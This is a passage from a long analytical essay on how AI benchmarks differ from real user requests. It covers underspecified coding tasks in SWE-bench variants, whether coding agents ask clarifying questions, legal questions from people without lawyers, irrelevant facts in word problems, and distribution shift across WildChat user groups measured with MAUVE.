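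*Saving SWE-Bench* (Garg, Steenhoek and Huang, 2026) also rewrites benchmark tasks to resemble what developers type to agents. According to *RealSWE*, this rewriting changes several properties of a request at once. That matters less to a company forecasting an agent's overall success rate than to one telling its users what to include in a request, because the second company needs to know the effect of each part.

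### What the hidden tests accept

When a request leaves out the desired behaviour, an agent may produce a sensible fix that the hidden tests reject. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes this fault in the original SWE-bench of 2023, where many issues were vague enough to allow several reasonable fixes but the tests accepted only one. To build SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 tasks, three per task, and kept 500 that passed. Removing the desired behaviour from one of those 500 task descriptions may bring the fault back.

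One of the sparse requests in *RealSWE* asks the agent to fix an error in Sphinx, a program for writing documentation. The error appears when two glossary terms differ only in their capital letters. An agent could treat "MySQL" and "mysql" as separate terms, or it could accept them as one term and stop reporting an error. A developer might accept either fix, but the tests may pass only one. Some of the lost points may therefore come from tests that no longer fit the request, as with the answer keys for the medical questions.

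Each SWE-Bench Pro task also includes a list of requirements describing the behaviour that the tests check. The researchers merged this list with the issue before sorting the text into categories. In bug reports, much of the list probably ended up under desired behaviour, so removing that category would also have removed a description of what the tests check. A user who adds one sentence about what should happen may therefore gain less than 8 points.

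In feature requests, the requirements probably ended up in the problem statement, because that category covers the change the user wants, so the sparse versions would still include them. This could partly explain why scores fell less for features than for bug fixes, and it would mean the agents knew more than most users would tell them. The agents also received the names and inputs of the functions they had to write whenever the original task supplied them.

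To find out how much of the drop in scores is unfair, someone would have to read the rejected fixes and judge whether each was a reasonable response to the request.

### Faulty tasks in the original benchmarks

Both source benchmarks also have faults in their original versions. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved reliably in 64 runs. The Decoder, in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, reported that at least 59.4% of these tasks had tests that reject correct solutions, which is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. The rate is probably lower among the other 362 tasks, since a faulty test is one reason a model would keep failing.

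OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but later estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes the faulty tasks as too strict, too vague or misleading. A separate audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15 to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. Some of these tasks have tests that require the exact class names the project's programmers chose.

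These faults don't all distort the comparison in the same direction. If no agent can pass a task in either version, the task adds nothing to the difference and makes the average fall look smaller. If 30% of the 381 tasks were like this, the fall of 6.4 points would come entirely from the other 70%, where it would average 9.1 points.

Memorisation would also hide some of the effect. OpenAI reports that SWE-bench Verified is increasingly contaminated, meaning models have seen its problems in training. A model that has memorised the published fix may solve the task even when the request doesn't describe the desired behaviour.

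Tests can also be too lenient. *SWE-ABS* (2026) added stricter tests to SWE-bench Verified, and the scores of leading agents fell sharply. One agent using Gemini 3 Pro Preview dropped from 77.4% to 65.4% but rose from second place to first, while another using the same model dropped from 74.2% to 56.8% and fell from 15th to 22nd. With lenient tests, an agent that guesses the wrong behaviour from a sparse request may still pass, which would make sparse requests look less harmful to performance than they are.

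### Whether the agent asks

An agent that doesn't know what the user wants could ask, but the standard SWE-bench tests give it nobody to ask. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, added a simulated user to SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o first shortened each issue to a vague summary. The researchers then compared three conditions:

- **Full:** the agent gets the original issue and can't ask questions.
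- **Hidden:** the agent gets only the summary and can't ask questions.
- **Interaction:** the agent gets the summary and can question a second copy of GPT-4o, which plays the user and has the original issue.

In a separate experiment, agents received either the full issue or the summary, and the researchers recorded whether the agents asked any questions in their first three turns. A neutral prompt told the agent to ask if something was unclear, and a stronger one told it that its success depended on having all the details.

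| Model | Vague issue, didn't ask: neutral | Vague issue, didn't ask: strong | Full issue, asked anyway: neutral | Full issue, asked anyway: strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 18% | 8% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 10% | 0% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 66% | 0% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% | 94% | 30% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 6% | 46% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

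Only Claude Sonnet 4 improved on both counts with the stronger prompt. Llama generated questions about almost everything when encouraged to, and Qwen never generated any. The stronger prompt had the opposite of its intended effect on DeepSeek-V2.

In the real-use sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, Claude Code also stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns. This figure isn't comparable with those in the table because many turns need no question. The researchers note that an earlier study of Claude Code found a much higher rate.

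### Whether the answers help

For the main comparison, Vijayvargiya and colleagues required the agents to ask questions. All six models resolved significantly more tasks than with the summary alone, but significantly fewer than with the full issue. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate on full issues. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 reached up to 80%, DeepSeek-V2 59% and Llama 54%.

These percentages express the agent's success rate after asking questions as a share of its success rate with the full issue. One passage of the paper wrongly describes them as the share of the loss that the questions recovered. Suppose an agent resolves 50% of tasks with the full issue, 20% with the summary and 40% after asking questions. It has reached 80% of its full success rate but recovered only 20 of the 30 lost percentage points, or 67%.

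The results for the two newest models are also uncertain because the reported figures conflict. In the text, Claude Sonnet 4 succeeds on about 42% of tasks after asking questions, and Qwen 3 Coder on about 46%. Another table, which splits the same tasks by whether the agent had learned which files to change, implies rates of about 62% and 55%.

The experiment differs from real use in ways that probably make questions look more helpful than they are:

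- The instruction told the agent that the user was holding back useful details, so it didn't have to notice the gap.
- The simulated user also had the developers' later discussion of the issue and a list of the files to change. A real user might know neither.
- GPT-4o had orders to make each summary too vague to solve. When the researchers compared the summaries with issues that were vague to begin with, the natural ones had more code snippets and error messages.

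Claude Sonnet 4 searched the code first and asked roughly four questions per task, mostly about how the program should behave. Qwen 3 Coder asked roughly six and often requested details it could have found in the code. Its success rate was slightly lower on tasks where it learned which files to change, and the researchers saw it search again for files the user had already named.

This fits the finding that the desired behaviour is what agents miss most in bug reports. An agent can look up an error or a file by itself, but it often can't tell from the code what the user would prefer. *RealSWE* suggests that agents ask about the desired behaviour before they start, but does not test this. *Asking What Matters* (2026) measures how much different kinds of information contribute to success and uses the results to train a model to ask better questions. *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (2026) also evaluates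 clarifying questions, in work on whole software projects.

### Facts that arrive over several messages

Users also add facts without being asked, often after seeing a first attempt. In the Claude Code sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after roughly 46% of prompts, and interrupted it in another 4.5%. A language model assigned these labels. Not every correction supplies a missing fact; in one example, the agent kept editing the wrong setting despite the user's repeated corrections.

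A sparse first request can therefore still lead to success. A model judge gave 87.5% of the sessions at least 50 points out of 100 for success. But the logs leave out sessions where the user gave up and saved none of the agent's work. The average score was 73.2, and Baumann and colleagues calculate that it would fall to 58.6 if 20% of all sessions had ended that way and scored zero. A test with a single request probably exaggerates how often users end up with nothing, but it doesn't measure the time they spend on corrections.

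In the comparison by Vijayvargiya and colleagues, every model did worse when it had to collect the facts by asking questions than when it had the full issue from the start. This is some evidence that getting facts late hurts performance. However, the agents didn't always ask for everything they needed, so the difference may also be due to missing facts.

A cleaner test would use three versions of the same task. The first would give the agent all the facts in one message. The second would spread the same facts over several messages. The third would also spread them out, then repeat everything in a final message. If the agent scored lower on the second version than on the first, the difference would be the effect of spreading out the facts. If the final message restored the score, the agent had probably lost track of what the user said earlier. If it didn't, the agent may have built too much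 on its early guesses to correct them.

An evaluator would also have to separate facts the user supplies late from changes of mind. If the user wanted the same thing all along, one set of hidden tests can mark every version, but a change of mind changes the right answer partway through. Baumann and colleagues report that users changed their goal in 4.6% of the sessions where the agent wrote practically all the code and in 8.0% of the others.

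Several benchmarks now test agents over whole conversations. *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026) has a simulated user describe tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The researchers chose these tasks because each has a complete description, but the tasks come from a narrow range of projects. *UserSWE* (2026) evaluates agents in conversations with users who change as the work goes on.

Any simulated user may be more helpful than a real one. Customer-service agents, for example, did better with simulated customers than with human ones. Baumann and colleagues describe two newer benchmarks, SWE-Together and SWE-Interact, that base their simulated users on recorded sessions with real developers. SWE-Together also takes its tasks from those sessions, so it doesn't rely on GitHub issues for the tasks or for how users describe them.

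## Legal questions from people without a lawyer

A person describing a legal dispute can write several paragraphs and still leave out the fact that decides it, and many people have no lawyer to ask them for that fact. At least one party had no lawyer in 27% of US federal civil cases from 2000 to 2019. The same is true of about three-quarters of the 20 million civil cases filed in state courts each year.

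Lou and Shin (2026) cite these figures in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* to question whether legal benchmarks can show that models will help such people. They define legal reasoning as applying the law to a well-formed question, and use "lawyering" for work that includes finding the relevant facts in a confused story and presenting them clearly. They argue that benchmarks test only legal reasoning, because someone with legal training has already done the lawyering.

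### An exam question and a tenant's account

Here is an invented question in the style of a bar exam, the test for new lawyers. The law in it is also invented:

> A state gives landlords 30 days after a tenant moves out to return the deposit or send a written list of deductions. A landlord who does neither in time must return the full deposit. A tenant who had paid a $1,200 deposit moved out on March 1. On April 12, the landlord sent a letter deducting $700 for cleaning. How much must the landlord return?

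The answer is $1,200, because the landlord sent the letter after 42 days. The tenant might describe the same dispute like this:

> my landlord stole my deposit can i sue him for fraud?? 6 yrs i lived there and never once paid late. two winters with NO heating and he laughed when i complained. he had to pay the guy downstairs $2,000 in 2019 over a broken step so everyone knows what hes like. i moved out march 1, left the place spotless, then weeks later i get a letter saying hes keeping 700 of my 1200 for cleaning. how much can i get back

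| Part of the message | What it is | What a model might do |
|---|---|---|
| "sue him for fraud" | Mistaken legal label | Explain fraud and miss the rule on deposits |
| Six years of rent paid on time | Irrelevant history | Treat a good payment record as a reason for a refund |
| Two winters without heating, and the landlord's laughter | Grievances | Add compensation to the refund |
| The neighbour's $2,000 | Irrelevant history | Use it to estimate what the tenant could win |
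| "left the place spotless" | A fact that matters only if the letter was on time | Discuss cleaning when the deadline may settle the dispute |
| "weeks later" | Missing date | Assume that the letter was late, or that it was on time |
| No mention of the state | Missing fact | Apply another state's law |

If the landlord sent the letter after March 31, the tenant should get back $1,200. If he sent it by then, he owes at least $500, and the other $700 depends on how clean the flat was. A good reply would include questions about which state the tenant lives in and what date is on the letter. It might also include one about the heating, which could support a separate claim, so an evaluator can't treat every complaint as irrelevant.

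### The argument and its evidence

Lou and Shin's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Legal benchmarks give models facts that someone with legal training has selected.
2. People without lawyers don't select their facts in this way.
3. Models do worse when their input differs in such ways.
4. Therefore, benchmark scores don't show that models are ready to help these people.

Lou and Shin write that every legal benchmark they know of, including LegalBench, LEXam and LegalBench-RAG, uses input prepared by lawyers. That may be true of the best-known ones, but *LexPilot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists several tests built around legal consultations, including LeCoDe (2025) and DLawBench (2026).

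Judges and court clerks told the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts, that filings by people without lawyers are often hard to read, omit important information or bury it in a long story. In an experiment with a mock online court, lay people and lawyers drafted claims from the same facts, and the lay people reported the relevant details less effectively. Retired judges, who didn't know who had written which claim, rated the lay claims lower overall, although some lay claims rated well and some lawyers' claims rated poorly. But these are court documents, and people may write differently to a chatbot.

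Most of the evidence that models do worse comes from studies outside law, on long texts, missing information and typing errors. One exception is a 2024 study in which models gave false answers to questions about federal court cases between 58% (GPT-4) and 88% (Llama 2) of the time, but Lou and Shin don't report that it compared lay and expert wording.

The conclusion is reasonable if it means that we can't tell from these benchmark scores how well models perform for people without lawyers. Showing that the scores are too high for them, and by how much, would require measuring the drop in performance on legal questions.

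### What the earlier studies measured

Lou and Shin misreport a study they rely on, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025). *What Prompts Don't Say* examines the instructions that developers write for applications such as a travel adviser. It found that in 41.1% of cases, a model met a requirement the developer had not stated, such as starting with a summary, at least 98% of the time. Lou and Shin write that 41.1% is how often models silently made up values for omitted facts, but the figure measures how often models correctly guessed what a developer wanted, so it is not evidence that they invent facts.

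Leaving a requirement out of the prompt lowered accuracy by 22.6% on average and by up to 93.1%, compared with fully specified prompts. Lou and Shin also write that this drop was up to 20 points, but the 20% figure refers to model updates, after which 5.9% of unstated requirements did worse by more than 20%.

They accurately summarize *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025). It tested 20 models on questions they should decline to answer definitively, and training for reasoning made them abstain 24% less often on average. Some of the questions have missing facts or false premises, like the tenant's message, but others have outdated information or no known answer, so the average doesn't show how models handle any one type. Extended reasoning did help with missing facts in the medical tests by Watanabe and colleagues, though comparing two cases may be easier than noticing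 a missing fact unprompted.

Lou and Shin also cite PromptRobust, whose typing errors were adversarial rather than typical of users.

### Law exam questions with added text

Lou and Shin tested the idea on 100 multiple-choice questions from LEXam, a benchmark based on law school exams. They gave the questions to three small OpenAI models (GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini). In one test, they put a typing error in every second, third or fourth word. The printed example is labeled "every four words" but has an error in nearly every second word, so either the label is wrong or the text contained more errors than stated. One of the errors turns "please" into "lease", a real word with a legal meaning.

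In another test, they put 10 or 30 sentences describing beautiful scenery before the question and the same number after it. They also inserted two such sentences between all the sentences and answer options. Accuracy generally fell in all these tests, and the models' ranking changed.

Lou and Shin show their results only in charts and present them as a starting point for discussion. With 100 questions, small differences can easily be due to chance. Suppose the added text makes ten right answers wrong and four wrong answers right. Accuracy falls by 6 points, but a split at least this uneven would happen about 18% of the time even if the text had no real effect. The researchers also removed the line breaks from the padded questions. They don't describe a version with neither line breaks nor scenery, so the change in layout may explain part of the loss.

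Scenery is also easy to recognise as irrelevant. The neighbour's $2,000 is a sum of money involving the same landlord, so a model could more easily mistake it for a relevant fact. Lou and Shin expect such facts to do more harm but didn't test them.

### Irrelevant facts in arithmetic

School arithmetic provides more evidence, because an evaluator can add a fact knowing that it won't change the answer. In 2023, Shi and colleagues added irrelevant sentences to grade-school word problems from the GSM8K dataset. According to *GSM-SEM* (2026), these additions often led models to reason incorrectly.

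GSM-NoOp, a 2024 test by Mirzadeh and colleagues, added a clause that looks useful but doesn't change the answer. In the rail-ticket problem, such a clause might be "the same ticket cost £9 less last year". The refund is still £63, but a model that first subtracts £9 from the price will answer £56.25. Qu and Gomes (2026) report in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* that accuracy fell by up to 65% on GSM-NoOp.

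In the same 2024 study, Mirzadeh and colleagues also reported lower accuracy across 25 models when they changed the names and numbers in the problems. That finding has held up less well. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) repeated the test with 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change in only 8. It did not retest the irrelevant clauses.

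Qu and Gomes rebuilt GSM-NoOp because the original data was never released. They also wrote a neutral version of each misleading clause, with the same length and numbers but nothing to suggest a calculation. They examined 346 pairs in which Llama 3.3 70B solved the neutral version and failed the misleading one. Copying the model's internal vectors for the problem text from the neutral version into the misleading one fully restored the probability of the right answer up to layer 22 of 80. By layer 36, copying them had almost no effect. Other experiments suggest that the model plans its calculation between these layers, so it seems to go wrong by including the irrelevant number in its plan.

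Newer reasoning models are less easily misled on some problems. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, added three kinds of text to existing benchmarks: a random document, an unrelated chat, or misleading text that a language model had written to resemble the question. These are the scores on AIME25, a set of 30 competition problems in mathematics:

| Model | Problem alone | Random document | Unrelated chat | Misleading text |
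|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 93.0 | 86.7 | 85.4 | 90.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 82.7 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 59.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 76.0 | 69.8 | 69.3 | 41.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.3 | 63.2 | 66.7 | 70.0 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro lost at most 6.4 points here, but misleading text lowered its score from 84.0 to 33.0 on MultihopRAG, which requires a model to combine facts from several documents. A tenant's dispute is arguably closer to that task than to a competition problem, because the model has to select which parts of the text to use.

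The study's headline figure, a fall of up to 80%, comes from a model with only 8 billion parameters. It is also based on the harmonic mean of 11 scores, which depends heavily on the lowest ones. With an ordinary mean, the same model's score falls by about 45%.

Other results conflict on how much the stronger models have improved. In *RE-IMAGINE* (2025), larger models had relatively little trouble with useless information in GSM8K problems. But in *DAGGER* (2026), which added facts about the people and objects already in Bangla word problems, reasoning models lost 14.2 to 19.9 points and other models up to 40.7. *BanglaMATH* (2025) reports a drop of about 20% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 after only two irrelevant facts were added. Models may be weaker in Bangla to begin with, so English speakers might see smaller losses.

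*How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) found that accuracy fell as researchers added more irrelevant facts, and fell more steeply in problems that took more steps. None of these studies tested the strongest models of 2026.

### Consultations written by lay people

Zhang and colleagues come closer to real legal questions. They asked 16 undergraduates, half of them law students, to read the facts of 50 Chinese civil cases for two minutes each. The students then wrote to a legal assistant from memory, as if they were the plaintiff. The outcome of each case depended on two disputed points, and legal experts had identified the key fact for each point.

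| Consultations that included | No legal training | Law students |
|---|---|---|
| Both key facts | 224 | 317 |
| One key fact | 97 | 59 |
| Neither | 79 | 24 |

The lay students left out at least one key fact in 44% of their consultations, and the law students did so in 21%. The two groups wrote messages of almost the same length, so the lay students used much of their space on less important facts. A real plaintiff would know the case better than someone who had read about it for two minutes, but would also have more grievances to include.

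The researchers gave the incomplete consultations to three models. DeepSeek-R1, acting as the model judge, classified the replies:

| Reply | GPT-5.4 | GLM-5 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said that information was missing | 7.3% | 5.8% | 4.2% |
| Gave advice for different possibilities | 31.7% | 34.7% | 27.4% |
| Gave general advice without mentioning the gap | 19.7% | 25.1% | 32.0% |
| Predicted the outcome | 41.3% | 34.4% | 36.3% |

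The last two rows add up to between 59.5% and 68.3%. In one example, a neighbour's sheep had eaten the user's crops, and the user took one of her sheep in return. After the police mediated, the user and the neighbour signed a document. The neighbour then took 500 bundles of cornstalks from the user's field. Kimi K2.5 told the user to go ahead and sue, without asking whether the document had given her the cornstalks.

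For the main benchmark, Zhang and colleagues used simulated consultations based on 432 other judgments, each in one version with the key facts and one without. Models predicted whether the court had supported, partly supported or dismissed each claim. A score of 1 means perfect agreement with the court, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Confusing "supported" with "dismissed" lowers the score more than other errors do.

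| Model | Key facts missing | After asking questions | All facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.431 | 0.518 | 0.646 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.428 | 0.479 | 0.623 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.357 | 0.428 | 0.592 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.382 | 0.436 | 0.553 |

Claude Opus 5 recovered about 40% of the loss by asking a cooperative simulated user up to three rounds of questions. In a separate test, the researchers prepared conversations in which the model's questions failed to bring out the key facts. Claude scored 0.386 with these conversations, lower than with no questions, and the GPT and Gemini models also did worse. This is some evidence that extra, unhelpful detail can harm legal predictions too.

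Lou and Shin warn that better models could widen the gap between people with and without lawyers. Of the ten models tested, the three that scored highest with all the facts also lost the most when key facts were missing. But Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol still scored highest on the incomplete consultations, so a wider gap doesn't have to mean worse help for people without lawyers. Some gap is unavoidable, as with the incomplete medical questions.

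### When the user names the wrong problem

None of these legal tests separates the effects of all the features of the tenant's message. The paired consultations isolate the effect of missing facts, but nobody varied the legal label while keeping the facts the same. Lou and Shin think the most worrying outcome, and probably the most likely, is that a model accepts a user's mistaken legal premise and builds its answer on it, but they give no data for this. In medicine, Lim and colleagues found that firmly stated wrong opinions lowered accuracy, but they attributed those opinions to doctors.

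One reply printed by Zhang and colleagues shows that a model can avoid the mistake, though a single example can't show how often models do. A worker with unpaid wages wrote that a man named Shi had clearly hired him, though Shi said a foreman had. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview explained who would owe the wages in each case and recommended naming both men in the claim.

If the tenant asks about suing for fraud, a model could correctly reply that nothing in the message proves fraud, and the tenant might then give up on a deposit that the landlord has to return. An evaluator should therefore give full marks only if the reply also identifies the deposit claim. To see how much the tenant's legal label affects the answer, the evaluator could change only "sue him for fraud" to "get my deposit back" and compare the replies.

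## Models trained on one group of users and used by another

An evaluator who tests a model on real messages still has to choose whose messages to use, and from when. Seegmiller and Preum studied that choice with a method they call LENS, in which they trained small models on prompts from one group of real users and tested them on prompts from another.

All the prompts came from *WildChat*, a dataset of conversations with ChatGPT. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) let anyone use ChatGPT for free on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, if they agreed to have their conversations published. Between April 2023 and May 2024 they collected about a million conversations from 204,736 internet addresses.

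### Dividing the prompts

Seegmiller and Preum kept the first message and first reply of each English conversation, about 479,000 pairs, and divided them in three ways:

- **Time:** twelve equal batches in date order, which the study calls months. Models learned from earlier months and answered prompts from a later one.
- **User group:** early, middle or late arrivals who sent few, some or many prompts a day. One of the nine combinations had too little data, which left eight.
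- **Place:** California, Massachusetts, Michigan, New York, Pennsylvania, Paris, Moscow, Krasnodar Krai in southern Russia, and Tokyo.

Each setting pairs a training group with a different test group, so training on California and testing on Tokyo is one setting and the reverse is another. There are 56 settings for user groups, 72 for places and 64 for time, for a total of 192.

The researchers started from three base models, which have learned to continue text but not yet to follow instructions: Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 with 14 billion, and Llama 3 with 8 billion. They fine-tuned (further trained) each base model separately on each of 27 training sets, producing 81 models. Each training set contained 5,000 to 10,000 prompts from one group and ChatGPT's replies to them.

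In every setting, the model trained on one group and tested on another was compared with an "oracle", a copy of the same base model fine-tuned on the test group's prompts. The oracle's training data did not include the test prompts. Both models answered the same 100 prompts, and GPT-4o chose the better answer or declared a tie.

### How MAUVE compares two collections of text

To measure how far apart the groups were, Seegmiller and Preum mainly used MAUVE. Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, designed it to compare machine-written text with human text, but it works on any two collections:

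1. A language model turns every text into an embedding, the list of numbers described in the section on translation.
2. A program pools the two collections and sorts texts with similar embeddings into clusters.
3. The program counts what share of each collection falls into each cluster.
4. It mixes the two sets of shares in many different proportions and measures how far each collection is from each mixture.
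5. Each mixture gives two numbers, which mark a point on a graph. The points form a curve, and the area under it is the score.

A score of 1 means the two collections have the same share of texts in every cluster. Lower scores mean the shares differ more.

Here are two invented collections, P and Q, sorted into three clusters:

| Cluster | P | Q | Half-and-half mixture, R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 60% | 20% | 40% |
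| Stories | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| Homework | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The distance from P to the mixture is a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

**KL(P, R) = sum over all clusters of P × ln(P / R)**

Here that is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.4) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.4) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.2) = 0.105, and the distance from Q to the mixture is the same. Comparing P directly with Q would fail if Q had no stories, because the formula would then divide by zero. The mixture avoids this because it contains every kind of text found in either collection.

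MAUVE converts each distance into e^(−c × KL), where c is a constant that the researcher chooses. With c = 5, this mixture gives the point (0.59, 0.59), and the area under the whole curve is about 0.66. The choice of c makes a large difference:

| Collections | Score with c = 1 | Score with c = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 1 | 1 |
| P and Q above | 0.97 | 0.66 |
| No cluster in common | 0.50 | 0.004 |

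A MAUVE score therefore means little by itself, and *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022) recommends using the scores only to compare collections. The score also depends on the number of texts. In *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026), every text generator scored higher with 128 samples than with 1,024, and one fell from fourth place to eighth as the sample grew. *SOL* (2026) shows that the score also depends heavily on the number of clusters.

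Seegmiller and Preum used 1,000 prompts from each side in every setting, so their scores are comparable with one another. They also compared pairs of random samples from all the English prompts, which shows what score to expect when there is no real difference:

| Comparison | MAUVE | Δ-score | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random samples | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| User groups | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Time | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.24 |
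| Places | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.16 |

In every column, a lower score means the two sets of prompts are further apart. The Δ-score is the chance that a prompt from the test group is more typical of the training group than one of the training group's own prompts. BLEU counts the word sequences that two collections share. The comparisons rank in the same order on all three measures. The user groups were slightly closer together than random samples on a fourth measure, perplexity, which is based on how badly a model predicts the new text.

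These distances are a poor measure of the spelling and grammar that earlier sections dealt with. *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation* (2022) found that a text's cluster explained only about 20% of the variation in how much of the text consists of punctuation and common words such as "the". A MAUVE score of 0.05 between places probably reflects what people asked for more than how well they typed.

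### What a 73% loss means

The study's abstract reports "large performance drops (73% average loss)", and a newsletter, *What Distribution Shift Looks Like in Everyday LLM Use*, repeated the figure as a "73 percent average performance loss". This sounds as if a model that used to get 80% of questions right now gets about 22% right. But the study had no answer key and didn't measure accuracy. The 73% is the share of head-to-head comparisons that the oracle won:

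| Comparison | Lost to the oracle | Beat the oracle | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 44.4% | 37.1% | 15.9% |
| User groups | 87.2% | 1.8% | 9.3% |
| Places | 88.2% | 1.0% | 8.8% |
| All 192 settings | 73.3% | 13.3% | 11.3% |

The rows add up to about 98%, and the paper doesn't explain the remainder.

A model as good as the oracle would still lose many comparisons. If two equal models tie 15% of the time, each loses half of the other 85%, or 42.5%. The models trained on older prompts lost 44.4%, barely more than that. They did slightly worse than the oracles, losing 7.3 percentage points more often than they won.

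A loss rate also depends on how readily the judge declares a tie. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on WildChat and compared it with Vicuna, another small chatbot. Vicuna lost 30.9% of the comparisons, won 20.0% and tied the rest. That loss rate is lower than 44.4%, but Vicuna trailed its opponent by 10.9 points, more than the models trained on older prompts did.

For user groups, the paper's text rounds the loss rate to 88% in some places and 87% in others. The oracle won 98% of the comparisons that had a winner, far more than the half expected if the two models were equal. But the loss rate doesn't measure how much worse the answers were. The judge had instructions to consider depth, creativity and level of detail along with accuracy. If two models answered every question correctly and one was always a little more thorough, the other could lose every comparison.

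### Why the oracles won so often

The distance between the groups doesn't explain the difference between the 44% and 88% loss rates. User groups were closer together than time periods, as measured by MAUVE, but their models lost about twice as often. Within the time settings, however, distance and loss rate both rose as the gap between training and testing grew.

The way the researchers trained the oracles partly explains this. For places and user groups, all of an oracle's training prompts came from the test group. For time periods, they came from every month up to and including the test month. If the test month was the eighth, only about an eighth of the oracle's prompts came from it, and many of the others came from the same months as its opponent's prompts. This made the time settings a much milder test.

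The time settings are also confounded, because WildChat ran on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and from January 2024 GPT-4 wrote more of the replies. An oracle trained on later data could have training data with a larger share of GPT-4 replies, so it might perform better because those replies were better, even if users' prompts had not changed.

In the comparisons between places and between user groups, models almost always won on their own group's prompts and lost on the other's. Each group served as the training group in one setting and the test group in the reverse, so if the Tokyo model were simply better than the Michigan model, it should have won on both groups' prompts. A general preference for long answers by GPT-4o, the judge, wouldn't produce this pattern either, although model judges can make other errors on untidy text.

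The oracles clearly learned something specific to their groups, but it may have been the habits of a few prolific users rather than how people in Tokyo or Michigan generally write. Among the typical prompts that Seegmiller and Preum print from each place, both distinct examples from Pennsylvania ask for a script about American college sports, and both from Massachusetts ask for a "vividly detailed" story. A few users could have written a large part of a place's prompts. Seegmiller and Preum kept the test prompts out of the oracles' training data, but they don't describe keeping out other prompts by the same users. An oracle might then do better because it was trained on dozens of requests from the person who wrote the test prompt.

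Templates could have a similar effect. Several of the high-volume prompts the researchers read used one template, which asks for a "VERY SHORT" reply to a message in a discussion. Removing exact duplicates doesn't remove these prompts, because the message is different each time. A model trained on many of them learns to give brief replies with no introduction, which win on that template but lose when somebody asks for an essay.

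Two further tests would help. One would keep all of each user's prompts in either training or testing. The other would divide users into random groups and compare the models trained on them in the same way. Seegmiller and Preum measured the distance between random samples but don't report a loss rate for them, so it is unclear how often an oracle does better when the groups differ only by chance. Their repository, *pkseeg/lens*, lists its code as "TBD".

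### What this says about larger models

The results matter most to a company that fine-tunes a small model on its own customers' messages. They are a good reason to test the model again before selling it to a different kind of customer.

These results are much weaker evidence about large general models. Developers train those on text from many sources, while each model in this study learned to follow instructions from a few thousand prompts by one group. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model lost slightly more often than the 7-billion one on user groups (89.2% against 87.8%), but both are small, so the difference provides little evidence about models many times larger. The study also has no model trained on a mixture of groups, which Seegmiller and Preum mention as a limitation. Testing one would be the most useful comparison for a developer, who could mix the data more easily than train a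 separate model for every group.

The study also doesn't show whether untidy writing caused any of the losses. The groups differed in topic and task as well as wording. In one case they apparently differed in language too, since a printed example from Paris is in French despite the restriction to English prompts. Comparing two collections of natural text can't separate these causes the way the matched pairs in earlier sections can.

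### How prompts change over time

In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot over six months in 2024 and compared them with a daily sample of all conversations. Across the whole service, users' sentences became about 1.5 times as long. Simple factual questions fell from 62.4% of tasks to 49.2%, while requests to write something rose from 6.1% to 11.6%.

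Most of the change came from new users, who wrote differently from their first conversations. The same person's sentences grew by only 6 to 10%, so people learning to use the chatbot better does not seem to explain most of the change. This supports the suggestion in *How To Do Things With Prompts* that ChatGPT prompts changed because different people had started using it.

An evaluator who collects new messages from the same panel of users every few months could therefore miss most of the change, so the sample has to include people who have just joined.

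Other research on WildChat also found that users have stable phrasing habits. According to Hicke and Tomlinson, *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) concluded that users settle into a way of phrasing requests within their first three to five conversations. *Show or Tell?* (2026) reports that users try different phrasings at first but tend to settle on one with experience.

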